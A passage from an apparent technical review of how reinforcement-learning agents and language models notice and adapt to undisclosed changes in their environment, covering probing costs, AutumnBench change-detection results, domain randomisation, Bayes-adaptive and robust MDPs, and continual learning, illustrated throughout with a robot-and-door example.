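| | New method | Best alternative | Random probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 75.6% | 59.5% | 33.9% |
| Rounds until the first alarm | 14.9 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| Error in the estimated force | 0.151 | 0.227 | 0.364 |
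| Results below the promised lower bound | 15.4% | 16.7% | 20.2% |

The alternatives are Nguyen and Huynh's adaptations of published methods, and all share the same test movements, calibration data and recovery procedure. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how to choose and interpret probes, but weaker evidence about how well the original methods work as complete systems.

Detection rates also varied widely between robots. Even with probing, the method found only 16.5% of faults in Humanoid, where one alternative found 24%, compared with 99.5% in Swimmer, a simple swimming robot.

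A further test calibrated the method on one severity of fault and then applied it to others. The new method compensated for faults better than any alternative, but its average regret over faulty and healthy machines was higher than that of the best alternative at all four severities. When motors kept half their force, for example, its regret was 0.769, compared with 0.722 for the best alternative. Nguyen and Huynh attribute this to errors in locating faults, raising alarms and choosing the fallback, which a better estimate of severity can't correct. In an inventory task where the fault was a supplier who delivered only part of each order, the method wrongly signalled that it was ready to fulfil contracts more often than the best alternative did.

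The method assumes that at most one part has changed and that the response grows linearly with the severity of the fault. In a simulated battery pack, where the response is nonlinear, using the size of the score made the estimates worse. Slight faults can't be distinguished from noise. The lower bounds are estimates that depend on the model being right, as the violation rates of 15% and more show. All the results come from simulation.

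A more basic limit is that the library of test movements covers only the parts someone thought to test. A robot with a test for every joint would still not detect that the detour had become shorter.

### What a probe costs

The robot at the door can check whether the detour has improved by taking it once. If nothing has changed, the robot loses 0.976 − 0.81 = 0.166. If the detour now takes one step, the robot gains 0.024 in that run and in every later one. With a 5% probability that the detour has improved, the probe is worthwhile only if the robot has at least about 130 runs left. With a 50% probability, seven runs are enough.

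The same reasoning applies to a door that the robot has given up on. After three failures, its belief that the door is broken is 87%. If it carries this belief into the next run, it will take the detour on that run and every later one, because it gets no new evidence about the door. In the 13% of cases where the door works and the failures were bad luck, the robot permanently loses 0.166 per run.

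Suppose the robot instead pushes once at the start of the next run and takes the detour if the push fails. This lowers its return in that run by 0.052 on average. The push succeeds with probability 0.106, and a success raises the return of each later run by 0.166, so the expected gain is 0.017 per later run. The gain makes up for the loss after about three later runs, so the best policy for a single run can be a bad one for a robot with many runs ahead. The extra push is also much more worthwhile than testing the detour, because the potential gain is larger and a failed push wastes only one step.

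A probe can also do damage. Testing a vehicle's brakes or steering means using them when the journey doesn't require it. In their driving and power-grid tests, Nguyen and Huynh followed each pulse with an equal one in the opposite direction. On three simulated robots, stronger pulses kept improving the estimate of the fault up to the maximum they tried, 0.35, but performance after recovery barely improved beyond a strength of 0.25.

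Probing also takes time. In a test of short deadlines, the method found 20% of faults with two probes before the new task arrived and 48% with four. A probe also shows only how the environment behaves at the time the agent makes it. If the environment keeps changing, the agent has to repeat its probes, and how often depends on how frequently changes happen and how much they matter.

### People and language models looking for a changed rule

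AutumnBench, a set of puzzle environments for people and AI systems, involves both choosing informative actions and noticing unexpected results. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built 43 small grid worlds, including imitations of board games, Atari-style games and simple models of phenomena such as plant growth. The player first explores a world without rewards or instructions about its rules, and can reset it at any time. The player then takes one of three tests, one of which is change detection.

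In this test the world starts normal, and at some point one rule changes. The player must announce the change and then pick the earliest frame that shows it. Picking the correct frame or the one just before it earns 1 point, and picking any earlier frame earns 0. Later frames earn partial credit, which falls to 0.71 at twice the correct time and 0.44 at three times, but never below about 0.20.

Detecting a change in this test is easier than noticing an undisclosed one in ordinary work, for two reasons. Players know from the instructions that a rule will change and that they should look for it. Warrier and colleagues also define the moment of change as the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. Even in the seventeen worlds that involve chance, a player who knows the rules never has to decide whether an observation reflects a change or bad luck.

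The change can still take a while to happen, because it requires a particular condition that may depend on what the player does. An agent acting at random triggered it within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average, but never triggered it in two of the worlds.

The main study used five language models, all released between March and July 2025. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The average scores were:

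| Model | Change detection | Predicting hidden parts of a frame | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

The scoring rule makes the change-detection scores look even worse. Since any frame after the change earns about 0.20 or more, Claude 4 Sonnet must have scored zero on more than half the problems. Three of the six models scored below 16%. An agent that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then picked the last frame would average at least 16%, if the test allowed that many steps.

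The human score was 90.2% across all three tests, and people did better than the five original models in each. The study recruited 517 people online and had about 20 attempt each problem. It used the 80th percentile of their scores on that problem as the human score, to exclude participants who made little effort. Each model had one attempt. This difference in scoring exaggerates the gap between the models and an average participant, but it is too small to explain the whole gap.

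Warrier and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the models explore badly. People used 12.5% of their distinct actions for resets and another 12.5% for waiting, whereas every model used less than 7% for both together. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset. Repeating a sequence with one difference lets a player see what that difference does. The models' reasoning suggests that they treated only clicks and key presses as informative.

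The second explanation is that the models don't revise their beliefs. Even when a model recognised that an observation contradicted a rule it had learned, it often kept using the rule. Most of the evidence for this comes from the prediction test, so applying it to change detection is plausible but indirect. Neither explanation has causal support yet. Warrier and colleagues say that an experiment would need to manipulate resets to establish whether they cause better learning.

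Other results in the study suggest that knowing the rules isn't enough to detect a change, because an agent must also choose actions that would expose it. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules while exploring, the highest share of the five original models, but came fourth among them in change detection. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had direct access to each world's true rules, acted at random, and compared the results under the old and new rules. It too scored below the human level.

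Claude Opus 4.6 made large gains over the earlier models in prediction and planning but none in change detection. With 43 problems and one attempt at each, a difference of two or three points means little, so its change-detection score is best treated as about the same as o3's. This is some evidence that noticing a changed rule is a separate skill that doesn't automatically improve with the others.

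The AutumnBench figures probably understate what current models can do, because all six models now have successors and ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen steeply. The figures also measure only detection, and in the AGNI tests some agents often recognised that something was wrong but did not get past the obstacle.

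## Training policies to adjust to changes

A robot that pushes a door two or three times and then takes the detour copes with a broken door even if nobody tells it about the fault. Training can produce this policy without designers working it out by hand, if some of the training doors are broken and the robot can remember its failures.

### Training on many versions of a task

Domain randomisation trains one policy on many transition functions. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a context c, such as the friction of a floor or the condition of a door. The training algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest average value:

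```
J(π) = Σ_c Pr(c) · J_c(π)
```

J_c(π) is the value of policy π in context c, which the policy doesn't observe. Roboticists use this method because a simulator never matches a real robot exactly. A policy that works in thousands of slightly different simulations has a better chance of working on the real machine.

If every training door opens with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, pushing is best for all of them, so a memoryless policy loses nothing by not knowing p. Suppose instead that half the training doors open with probability 0.8 and somebody has locked the other half:

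| Policy | Sound door | Locked door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always push | 0.976 | 0 | 0.488 |
| always take the detour | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| best memoryless policy (push with probability 0.3) | 0.853 | 0.777 | 0.815 |
| push once, then take the detour | 0.946 | 0.729 | 0.837 |
| see the door's condition and choose | 0.976 | 0.81 | 0.893 |

When trained on both doors, a policy with memory learns to test the door, while a policy without memory learns a compromise that is barely better than ignoring the door.

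The result also depends on how often the designers include each context in training. If only one real door in ten is locked, the policy trained on the half-and-half mixture has a value of 0.924, while the best policy has a value of 0.939. Adding more faults to the training mixture makes the policy more cautious, which lowers its value when faults are rare.

### Why reversed controls defeat a memoryless policy

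The compromise can be much worse than it is for the door. Benad and colleagues prove this for actuator inversion, where a command may have the opposite of its usual effect. Let c be +1 for normal wiring and −1 for reversed wiring:

```
P_c(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, c · a)
```

Let J₊(π) and J₋(π) be the values of a policy π with normal and reversed wiring. For a memoryless policy π, let −π be the policy that gives each command the probability π gives to the opposite command.

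1. A robot that follows π with reversed wiring moves exactly like one that follows −π with normal wiring. If the reward depends only on the robot's movements, J₋(π) = J₊(−π).
2. Assume that a policy and its opposite can't both do well with normal wiring, so that J₊(π) + J₊(−π) ≤ 2Δ for every memoryless policy.
3. If both kinds of wiring are equally likely, the average value of π is

```
½ [ J₊(π) + J₋(π) ] = ½ [ J₊(π) + J₊(−π) ] ≤ Δ
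```

The lower of two numbers can't exceed their average, so every memoryless policy has a value of at most Δ under at least one of the two wirings. If Δ is small compared with the best value for each wiring, no memoryless policy does well under both.

The strength of the result depends on the second step, which is an assumption about the task. Suppose one direction leads straight to the goal and the other leads off a ledge. A policy that goes right with probability q is worth q with one wiring and 1 − q with the other. These values add up to 1, so Δ is 0.5, although a robot that knew its wiring would get 1. If the wrong direction instead bumps the robot into a wall, the robot can choose a direction at random on every step and get 0.909 with either wiring. The smallest valid Δ is then at least 0.909, and the theorem rules out very little.

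The theorem doesn't cover policies with memory, which can detect reversed wiring from the result of a step. Suppose the goal is ten squares to the right along a corridor. A robot that always gives the command "right" gets 0.387 with normal wiring and 0 with reversed wiring, averaging 0.194. A robot that reverses its commands if the first step takes it left gets 0.387 with normal wiring and 0.314 with reversed wiring, averaging 0.351. At the ledge, however, memory wouldn't help, because the first mistake ends the run.

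### Overlapping and incompatible contexts compared

Benad and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, reaching with an arm and running. In the overlapping tasks, they varied continuous properties such as gravity and friction. In most of the incompatible ones, they reversed the controls or swapped two control channels. Each agent trained on 20 contexts, and the researchers then tested it on those and on 40 new ones, half of them outside the training range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

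| Method | What the policy receives | Overlapping | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | current state | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago | history, through a recurrent network | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Concat | current state and the true context | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| DMA*-SH, the new method | current state and an inferred context | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomisation without memory did as well as a policy that received the true context in the overlapping tasks, but much worse than all the other methods in the incompatible tasks. Amago doesn't receive the context either, but it has memory, so its score of 0.73 suggests that domain randomisation did poorly because it lacked memory. Amago's different learning algorithm and much larger network may also explain some of the gap.

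The task classification is also partly circular. Benad and colleagues define overlap by whether one memoryless policy can do well in all contexts, but they labeled the tasks partly by how well strong agents performed without context information. The gap between 0.71 and 0.41 therefore partly reflects how they sorted the tasks. The tasks with reversed controls are better evidence, because the theorem gives an independent reason to expect failure there.

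### Inferring the context from recent history

A policy can use its memory to estimate the context and act on the estimate. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) relied entirely on a recurrent network for this, which carries information from one step to the next. The network trained in simulations that varied friction, cube size and other properties, over ranges that the software widened as performance improved. The physical hand solved fully scrambled cubes in 20% of trials. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through a simulated run, the hand took longer to turn the cube and then recovered, which suggests the memory contained information about the current conditions.

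*RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) split training into two stages. First, a walking policy was trained in simulation with access to a short code computed from the true friction, payload and motor strength. Then a second network learned to estimate this code from about half a second of recent states and actions. On the real robot, the policy used the estimated code in place of the true one and could adjust to a new surface or load in a fraction of a second without further training.

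DMA*-SH learns to infer the dynamics from recent transitions, without the simulator's true parameters or labelled contexts. One network summarises a window of these transitions in eight numbers, and another uses the numbers to predict how the next action will change the state. If the controls are reversed, the prediction can be right only if the summary reflects the reversal. Training on prediction errors therefore forces information about the dynamics into the summary.

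To use the summary, the policy may need to multiply by the context. With reversed controls, for example, the correct command is the normal command multiplied by −1. A standard network that receives the context as an extra input can only approximate the product of two continuous inputs, by fitting together many linear pieces. In DMA*-SH, a third network turns the summary into some of the policy's weights, so the context can multiply what the policy computes. This probably explains part of why DMA*-SH scored higher than Concat, even though Concat receives the true context.

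The summary doesn't have to identify the context completely. Benad and colleagues found that the summaries in DMA*-SH contained less information about the context than those of a simpler version, yet the policy performed better. The summaries differed between the two kinds of wiring but were largely the same for different masses. The robot at the door could also use an incomplete summary, which would need to show whether p is above 0.299 but not its exact value.

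All these results for DMA*-SH come from simulations in which the context stayed fixed within each episode. The tests don't measure how well the method handles a change during an episode, when the window contains transitions from both before and after the change. A mistake at that point could be serious, because a policy that misidentifies the wiring sends exactly the wrong command.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

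These policies approximate the optimal policy of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a POMDP whose hidden state includes the unknown transition function. The agent's belief starts as a prior over transition functions. As in any POMDP, the optimal policy accounts for what each action would reveal.

Training a policy with memory by domain randomisation has the same objective as solving a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, with the mixture of training environments as the prior. If training worked perfectly, it would produce the Bayes-adaptive optimal policy for that mixture.

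Suppose the robot considers every p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of p is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). This is 0.5 at the start, 0.333 after one failure and 0.25 after two. If the robot has only one run, it should push twice and, if both pushes fail, take the detour, because 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.299.

If the robot has at least two more runs with the same door, it should push a third time. The extra push lowers the value of the current run by 0.011. If the push succeeds, which has probability 0.25, each later run is worth 0.842 instead of 0.81, so the expected gain is 0.008 per later run. A robot that loses its memory between runs can't benefit from this, so designers who reset the memory after every training episode rule out such exploration.

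Exact solutions are rarely possible, because the robot needs a separate decision for every combination of location, successes and failures, and a realistic task has thousands of unknown probabilities instead of one. Methods such as VariBAD (2020) train a network to compress the history into an approximate belief. VariBAD's training pulls this belief towards a single bell curve, which is a poor fit when the agent believes its controls are either normal or reversed. Benad and colleagues report that VariBAD failed on their reversed-control task, and they attribute the failure to this mismatch.

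### Limited training makes a visible task partially observable

An agent that sees the full state of every training environment may still need memory in a new one. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a limited set of training conditions turns even a fully observed MDP into a POMDP, because the agent is left uncertain about which transition function the new environment has. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, since the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge.

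Suppose the robot trains in ten buildings, each with its own wallpaper. The door is sound in nine and locked in one. The wallpaper identifies the building, so the best training policy is memoryless. It pushes in the nine buildings with sound doors and takes the detour in the tenth, for an average value of 0.959. In a new building, the robot can't tell from the wallpaper whether the door is locked. If one new door in ten is locked and the robot treats every new building as one of the nine, always pushing, the policy's average value is 0.878. Pushing twice and then taking the detour has an average value of 0.939 in both the old and the new buildings.

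Training selects the first policy, since 0.959 is more than 0.939. The robot has learned the training buildings perfectly, and training doesn't reward it for preparing to be wrong about the next building. In ordinary image classification, a wrong answer about one picture doesn't affect the next, but a robot that misjudges a door remains in front of it and can make the same mistake again.

More training buildings would help, especially if there were too many to memorise. Ghosh and colleagues instead suggest an approximate solution that uses an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. If the models disagree about a new environment, that is a sign that the agent's training doesn't settle what to do there. They report significant gains on Procgen, a collection of games with procedurally generated levels. Their argument also applies to an agent with no memory of the current run, because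 it can still avoid committing to one guess. For the robot, randomising between the door and the detour in new buildings gives 0.904, which is between the other two values.

### What outcome rewards teach about a key that fails

Most language model agents learn first from a huge collection of text and then from rewards. If the text has taught a model that a key opens a chest, rewards for success might make it more likely to keep trying the key after it fails, because using the key usually works, or they might make it more likely to try something else, because switching at the right moment is also rewarded. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in a small environment where they could calculate the right answer (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*).

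A chest blocks the exit from a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed game, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing". For the most reliable rules, 5% of games are changed, so the belief that the chest has changed rises to 21%, 57% and 87% after the key fails once, twice and three times, just as the robot's belief about its broken door did. The world contains 39 such rules with different obstacles and tools, and the researchers tested nine of them.

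On the last attempt, the hammer wins if the game has changed, and the key wins 80% of the time if it hasn't. With a belief of π that the game has changed, the agent should therefore switch when

```
π > 0.8 (1 − π),   which means π > 0.44
```

This is lower than the robot's threshold of 0.63. If the robot pushes once too often, it loses only time, because the detour always reaches the goal eventually, whereas the player on its last attempt loses everything if it chooses the wrong tool.

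The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted Bayesian player, which switched with a probability equal to its belief. They then used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the AGNI experiments, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The probabilities of choosing the hammer over the key were:

| Changed games | Failures | Ideal belief | Before rewards | After rewards | Better choice |
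|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | hammer |

Before training with rewards, the models reproduced the player's beliefs almost exactly, although they were given only its moves. The rewards then made them more likely to choose the better tool in each case, whether or not it was the familiar one. On a last attempt after two failures, choosing the hammer 77% of the time instead of 56% raises the chance of winning from about 47% to 52%, compared with 57% for always choosing it. On new problems in the study's first set of experiments, training with rewards closed 74% to 95% of the gap between the original models and the optimal policy.

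### When the right action is too rare to learn

The scripted player used the hammer often enough for the models to try it too. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then mixed in games by a second player. This player switched only after four failures, which was too late to matter under the step limits used for the rewards. Mixing the games let them vary how often the training games showed a switch after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000.

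Models learned to switch in 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs at 1 in 23, but in none of the 90 runs at 1 in 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, the rewards reduced the small probability that the models had originally given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The key still won most games, so training kept reinforcing it.

Across all levels of rarity, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some in 19. In the successful runs, it learned a general strategy, roughly "after the usual tool fails, try the other one". In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during this training, yet its probability of choosing that tool rose by 93 percentage points.

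GRPO's use of groups explains when this happens. Since the method compares attempts at the same problem, it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. A group can therefore teach the switch only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. Let q_i be the probability that a single attempt at problem i does so, N the number of attempts in a group, and r the number of times the model sees each problem. The expected number of successful groups is

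```
D = Σ_i r · [ 1 − (1 − q_i)^N ]
```

A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when the expected number of successful groups was about 35. The chance was 10% at about 10 groups and 90% at about 80.

This count explains why bigger groups can be worse. With 102,400 attempts, groups of 4 cover 25,600 problems, of which about 1,280 have a changed chest. Groups of 256 cover 400 problems, of which about 20 have a changed chest, so at most about 20 groups can succeed, however often the model tries the hammer. Nine of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only one of 10 did with groups of 256. When each of the same 400 problems was shown eight times, all 10 runs with groups of 256 succeeded.

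A larger budget also helped. At 1 switch in 232 decisions, where every run had failed with the original budget, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times as many attempts. The formula gives 15.1 successes, but the researchers fitted their curve to 400 runs that appear to include these 20, so the match is probably not an independent test. One long run succeeded for 9 of 10 models. Splitting the same budget into eight shorter runs, each restarted from the original model, produced a success for only 3 of 10, because each restart lost the progress already made.

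### How far the small models can be trusted as a guide

The models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, and their language had 108 words. Large language models have seen many kinds of failure and many ways of responding to them, so they may switch much more often from the start. They can also reason about a failure before choosing an action. There is therefore no reason to expect them to need the same 35 successful groups. Even within the study, a lower learning rate doubled or tripled that number, and a formula fitted to some training recipes didn't predict the results for lower learning rates or new model sizes.

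A method that compares attempts can't directly reward an action that no attempt contains. This limit comes from the algorithm, so it should apply to real agents too. It fits the AGNI results, where ordinary GRPO in unchanged environments didn't help a model keep a larger share of its success rate after a change. Calculating how often a real agent already tries the right response would be harder, because somebody has to know that response in advance.

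Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on ordinary text. After one failure, its final version switched 95% of the time for rules it held weakly and 74% of the time for rules it held strongly. Nobody knows what prior the model's training gave it, so it is impossible to tell whether either rate is too high. The model won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid commands. The researchers couldn't run the reinforcement learning experiment on it.

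### Learning after deployment

The policies described so far all have fixed weights after training. An agent that keeps changing its weights can also learn responses that its training never covered. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues tried this with simulated robots in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026). Their learning algorithm updates the policy after every step, using only the latest transition. Each robot spent 500,000 steps in its familiar environment. The researchers then changed the environment abruptly and let the robot learn for another 1.5 million steps.

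| Change | Success before learning | Highest success | Average while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| four-legged robot: one leg stuck | 6% | 97% | 75% |
| four-legged robot: slippery floor | 0% | 68% | 28% |
| four-legged robot: goals moved | 0% | 85% | 44% |
| robot arm pushing a cube: goal moved | 0% | 78% | 23% |
| humanoid carrying a box: damaged joints | 8% | 25% | 12% |

Each row shows the method with the highest peak. The result for the broken leg is impressive because the robot had to find a new way to walk, and then mostly kept it. The arm also learned to push the cube to its new goal, but its success rate then fell to about 20% as training continued. No one would be there to stop a real robot's learning at the best moment, so the average is a better guide to usefulness than the peak. The result for the slippery floor is hard to interpret because the paper gives the new friction coefficient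 as −1.8, and a real floor's coefficient can't be negative.

This kind of learning needs a reward after the change. The simulated robots received one at every step, based partly on their progress towards the goal, but an agent that fixes software for a customer may not find out whether its work was correct. Continued learning also can't adapt a policy to a dormant change, because nothing in the agent's experience differs. It also takes time. At 20 decisions a second, 1.5 million steps would take about 21 hours.

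Reusing old data can save some of that time, because the robot's old data about the detour are still correct. But its many old successes at the door would outweigh the recent failures, as they did for the planner that averaged all its pushes. Wang, Hon and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift*, therefore filter old trajectories by how well their states match the new environment, then give more weight to transitions that are still plausible there.

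### Loss of plasticity and forgetting

A neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. One remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets a few of the least useful units. Another, layer normalisation, keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale. In experiments by Vitchutripop and colleagues, layer normalisation raised the peak on the slippery floor from 37% to 68% but lowered it for the broken leg from 97% to 86%. Limiting the size of each update seemed to matter more. With Adam, the most common method for updating neural networks, the robot with the broken leg never averaged above 19%. The Adam version lacked both the size limit and the short-term memory of recent updates that the others had, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

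Continued learning can also erase what the agent already knows. Vitchutripop and colleagues didn't test whether their robots could still walk normally after adapting to the broken leg. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) examines a related kind of forgetting, where the agent stops using its memory. In a toy task, the agent sees one of two signals, deals with some distractions and must then choose the action that matches the signal. It sees the same thing at the moment of choice whichever signal came earlier, so it has to remember the signal.

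Galozy first trained agents with both signals equally common, then continued training with one signal appearing in 98% of episodes. He measured how much the final choice depended on the signal, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2 (always a different action). It fell from above 1.9 to an average of 1.37. At that level, an agent chooses correctly at most 84% of the time for at least one signal. Rewards on the common signal stayed close to the maximum throughout, so an operator watching only the average reward would have missed this decline.

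The robot example shows why training gives little protection against such changes. If somebody locks the door in 2% of training runs, pushing twice and then taking the detour is worth only 0.008 more than always pushing. If the door is later locked half the time, the advantage of remembering the failed pushes rises to 0.325. The small advantage during training may not be enough to preserve the behaviour against other pressures on the weights.

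In Galozy's experiments, quadrupling the number of memory units didn't prevent the loss. The final dependence was about the same, and the results varied more. Showing the rare signal in 10% of episodes instead of 2% did help, keeping the dependence at 1.85. The networks were very small and the experiments used one artificial task, but the results suggest that a system that keeps learning should also keep practising the cases it rarely meets.

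## Guarantees against worst-case and repeated changes

Training on a mixture of environments maximises average performance, so the resulting policy can still do very badly in a rare environment. A robust MDP instead optimises a fixed policy for the worst transition function in a chosen set. For agents that keep learning, regret bounds limit the total loss while the environment changes repeatedly.

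### The best worst case

In a robust MDP, the designer replaces the single transition function P with an uncertainty set U of possible transition functions, then looks for the policy with the highest value under whichever member of U is worst for it:

```
max_π  min_{P in U}  V_P^π(s)
```

Here V_P^π(s) is the value of policy π in state s when the transition function is P. The simulation lemma bounds how much value a given policy can lose, whereas this formula is used to choose the policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea back to 1973 and describes it as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent then picks P. Much of the modern theory builds on work that Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published in 2005.

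If the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, a robust Bellman equation gives the solution:

```
V(s) = max_a  min_{P(·|s,a) in U(s,a)}  Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]
```

U(s, a) contains the allowed probabilities for the states that can follow s and a. The only difference from the ordinary equation is the minimum.

Suppose the robot knows only that its door opens with a probability p between 0.1 and 0.8. The opponent chooses p = 0.1, so always pushing is worth 0.526, and pushing once before taking the detour is worth 0.756. The robust choice is the detour, which is worth 0.81 whatever p is. If p is actually 0.8, the detour earns 0.166 less per run than always pushing. If the robot instead knows that p is at least 0.4, always pushing is worth at least 0.870, so it is the robust choice. The robust choice depends only on the lower end of the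 range, and it switches from the detour to the door when that end rises above the earlier threshold of 0.299.

The guarantee also covers changes during a run. The worst p is 0.1 at every push, so an opponent who could reset p before each push would gain nothing. The door can change any number of times without notice, and the detour's value stays at 0.81 as long as the transition function stays within the set.

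### Why the set has to be rectangular

The robust Bellman equation picks the worst case separately for each state and action. This is valid only if U contains every combination of these worst cases, a property called rectangularity. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) distinguishes two versions. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the probabilities for each state and action vary independently, while an s-rectangular set requires independence only between states, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state can be linked. If the set is also convex (it contains all mixtures of its members), some memoryless policy is optimal in both versions, although with linked actions it may have to choose at random.

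Real faults are often linked across states. Suppose the robot has to pass two doors in a row, and at most one of them is rusty. Always pushing has a value of at least 0.462. A rectangular set that allows either door to be rusty must also allow both to be, which lowers the worst-case value to 0.249. If another route reaches the goal on the eleventh step, with a value of 0.349, a robot that plans with the rectangular set takes that route, even though the two doors can't both be rusty.

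Leaving out the impossible combinations makes the problem much harder. The opponent's best choice at one door now depends on its choice at the other, so nobody can solve the problem one state at a time. Grand-Clément gives a proof of this difficulty, adapted from earlier work, in which the agent doesn't even have a decision to make:

1. An agent moves between n towns and earns 1 whenever it is at home. The opponent chooses the transition probabilities, using only existing roads.
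2. The probabilities of arriving at each town must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of leaving it. This condition links all the towns.
3. The opponent wants to keep the agent away from home, but the condition limits the average time between visits to n steps.
4. The worst value reaches its lowest conceivable level, 1/(1 − γⁿ), only if there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

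Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist. Even calculating the worst case of one fixed policy can therefore be intractable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that non-rectangular sets lack Bellman operators that shrink the error each time they are applied.

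Some robust Markov decision processes with non-rectangular uncertainty sets can still be solved through a Bellman equation. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, each of these sets has an equivalent rectangular set. Designers who want to use a Bellman equation therefore mostly have to accept some worst cases that cannot occur.

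### Choosing the set

One way to choose the set of possible transition functions is to put a confidence interval around each estimated transition probability. If the set contains the true transition function with probability 95%, the robust policy achieves at least its calculated worst-case value with probability at least 95%.

If the robot has pushed the door five times and succeeded four times, an exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.284 to 0.995, so the robust choice is the detour. After eight successes in ten pushes, the interval starts at 0.444, so the robust choice is the door. The estimate of p is 0.8 in both cases, but the second estimate is based on more pushes.

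This method protects against having too little data, not against an undisclosed change. After 800 successes in 1,000 pushes, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.775 to 0.825. If the door then rusts and p falls to 0.1, the true value is far outside the interval. The 95% guarantee assumes that all the data came from one unchanging transition function. To prepare for a change, somebody has to decide which changes are possible, because the old data can't show this.

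### Is the robust choice too cautious?

The usual complaint about robust MDPs is that they give up too much in ordinary conditions to protect against unlikely ones. For the robot's door, the complaint is justified:

| Policy | Value at p = 0.1 | Value at p = 0.8 | Largest regret for any p from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always push | 0.526 | 0.976 | 0.284 |
| push up to three times, then detour | 0.677 | 0.975 | 0.133 |
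| push once, then detour | 0.756 | 0.946 | 0.054 |
| take the detour | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.166 |

The detour has the best worst-case value, but pushing the door once first has a much smaller worst-case regret. If p is either 0.1 or 0.8, taking the detour immediately is better on average than pushing once only if the probability of a rusty door is above about 72%. A designer with any idea how common rust is would rarely choose the robust policy.

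An example from Grand-Clément shows how the choice of set can make learning useless. It is like a machine with two buttons, where one gives a reward of 1 a step later and the other gives nothing, but somebody may have swapped the wires. With γ = 0.9, the best memoryless policy presses a random button every time and has a worst-case value of 2.37. A policy with memory presses a random button once, sees which one works and uses it from then on, for a value of 4.29.

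Suppose the designer widens the set to include every probability between the two wirings. The worst case becomes a machine on which either button works half the time, purely by chance. The agent learns nothing from pressing a button on this machine, so the value of the best policy falls back to 2.37. The robot's robust policy ignores the door for a similar reason, since testing it at p = 0.1 wastes time.

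### Distributionally robust reinforcement learning

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning usually defines the set by a distance from a nominal transition function, the one the agent trains on. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also determines how quickly a detector can notice a change. For a door with a nominal p of 0.8, the robust choice switches from the door to the detour when the allowed divergence, or radius, reaches about 0.585. The robot therefore pushes the door at a radius of 0.5 but never at 0.6, and few designers could tell which value better describes their building.

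These sets also exclude any change that makes a next state possible when it had zero probability before, because the divergence is then infinite and exceeds any finite radius. A robot trained this way has no protection against the waxed floor that makes it slide into a room it has never visited.

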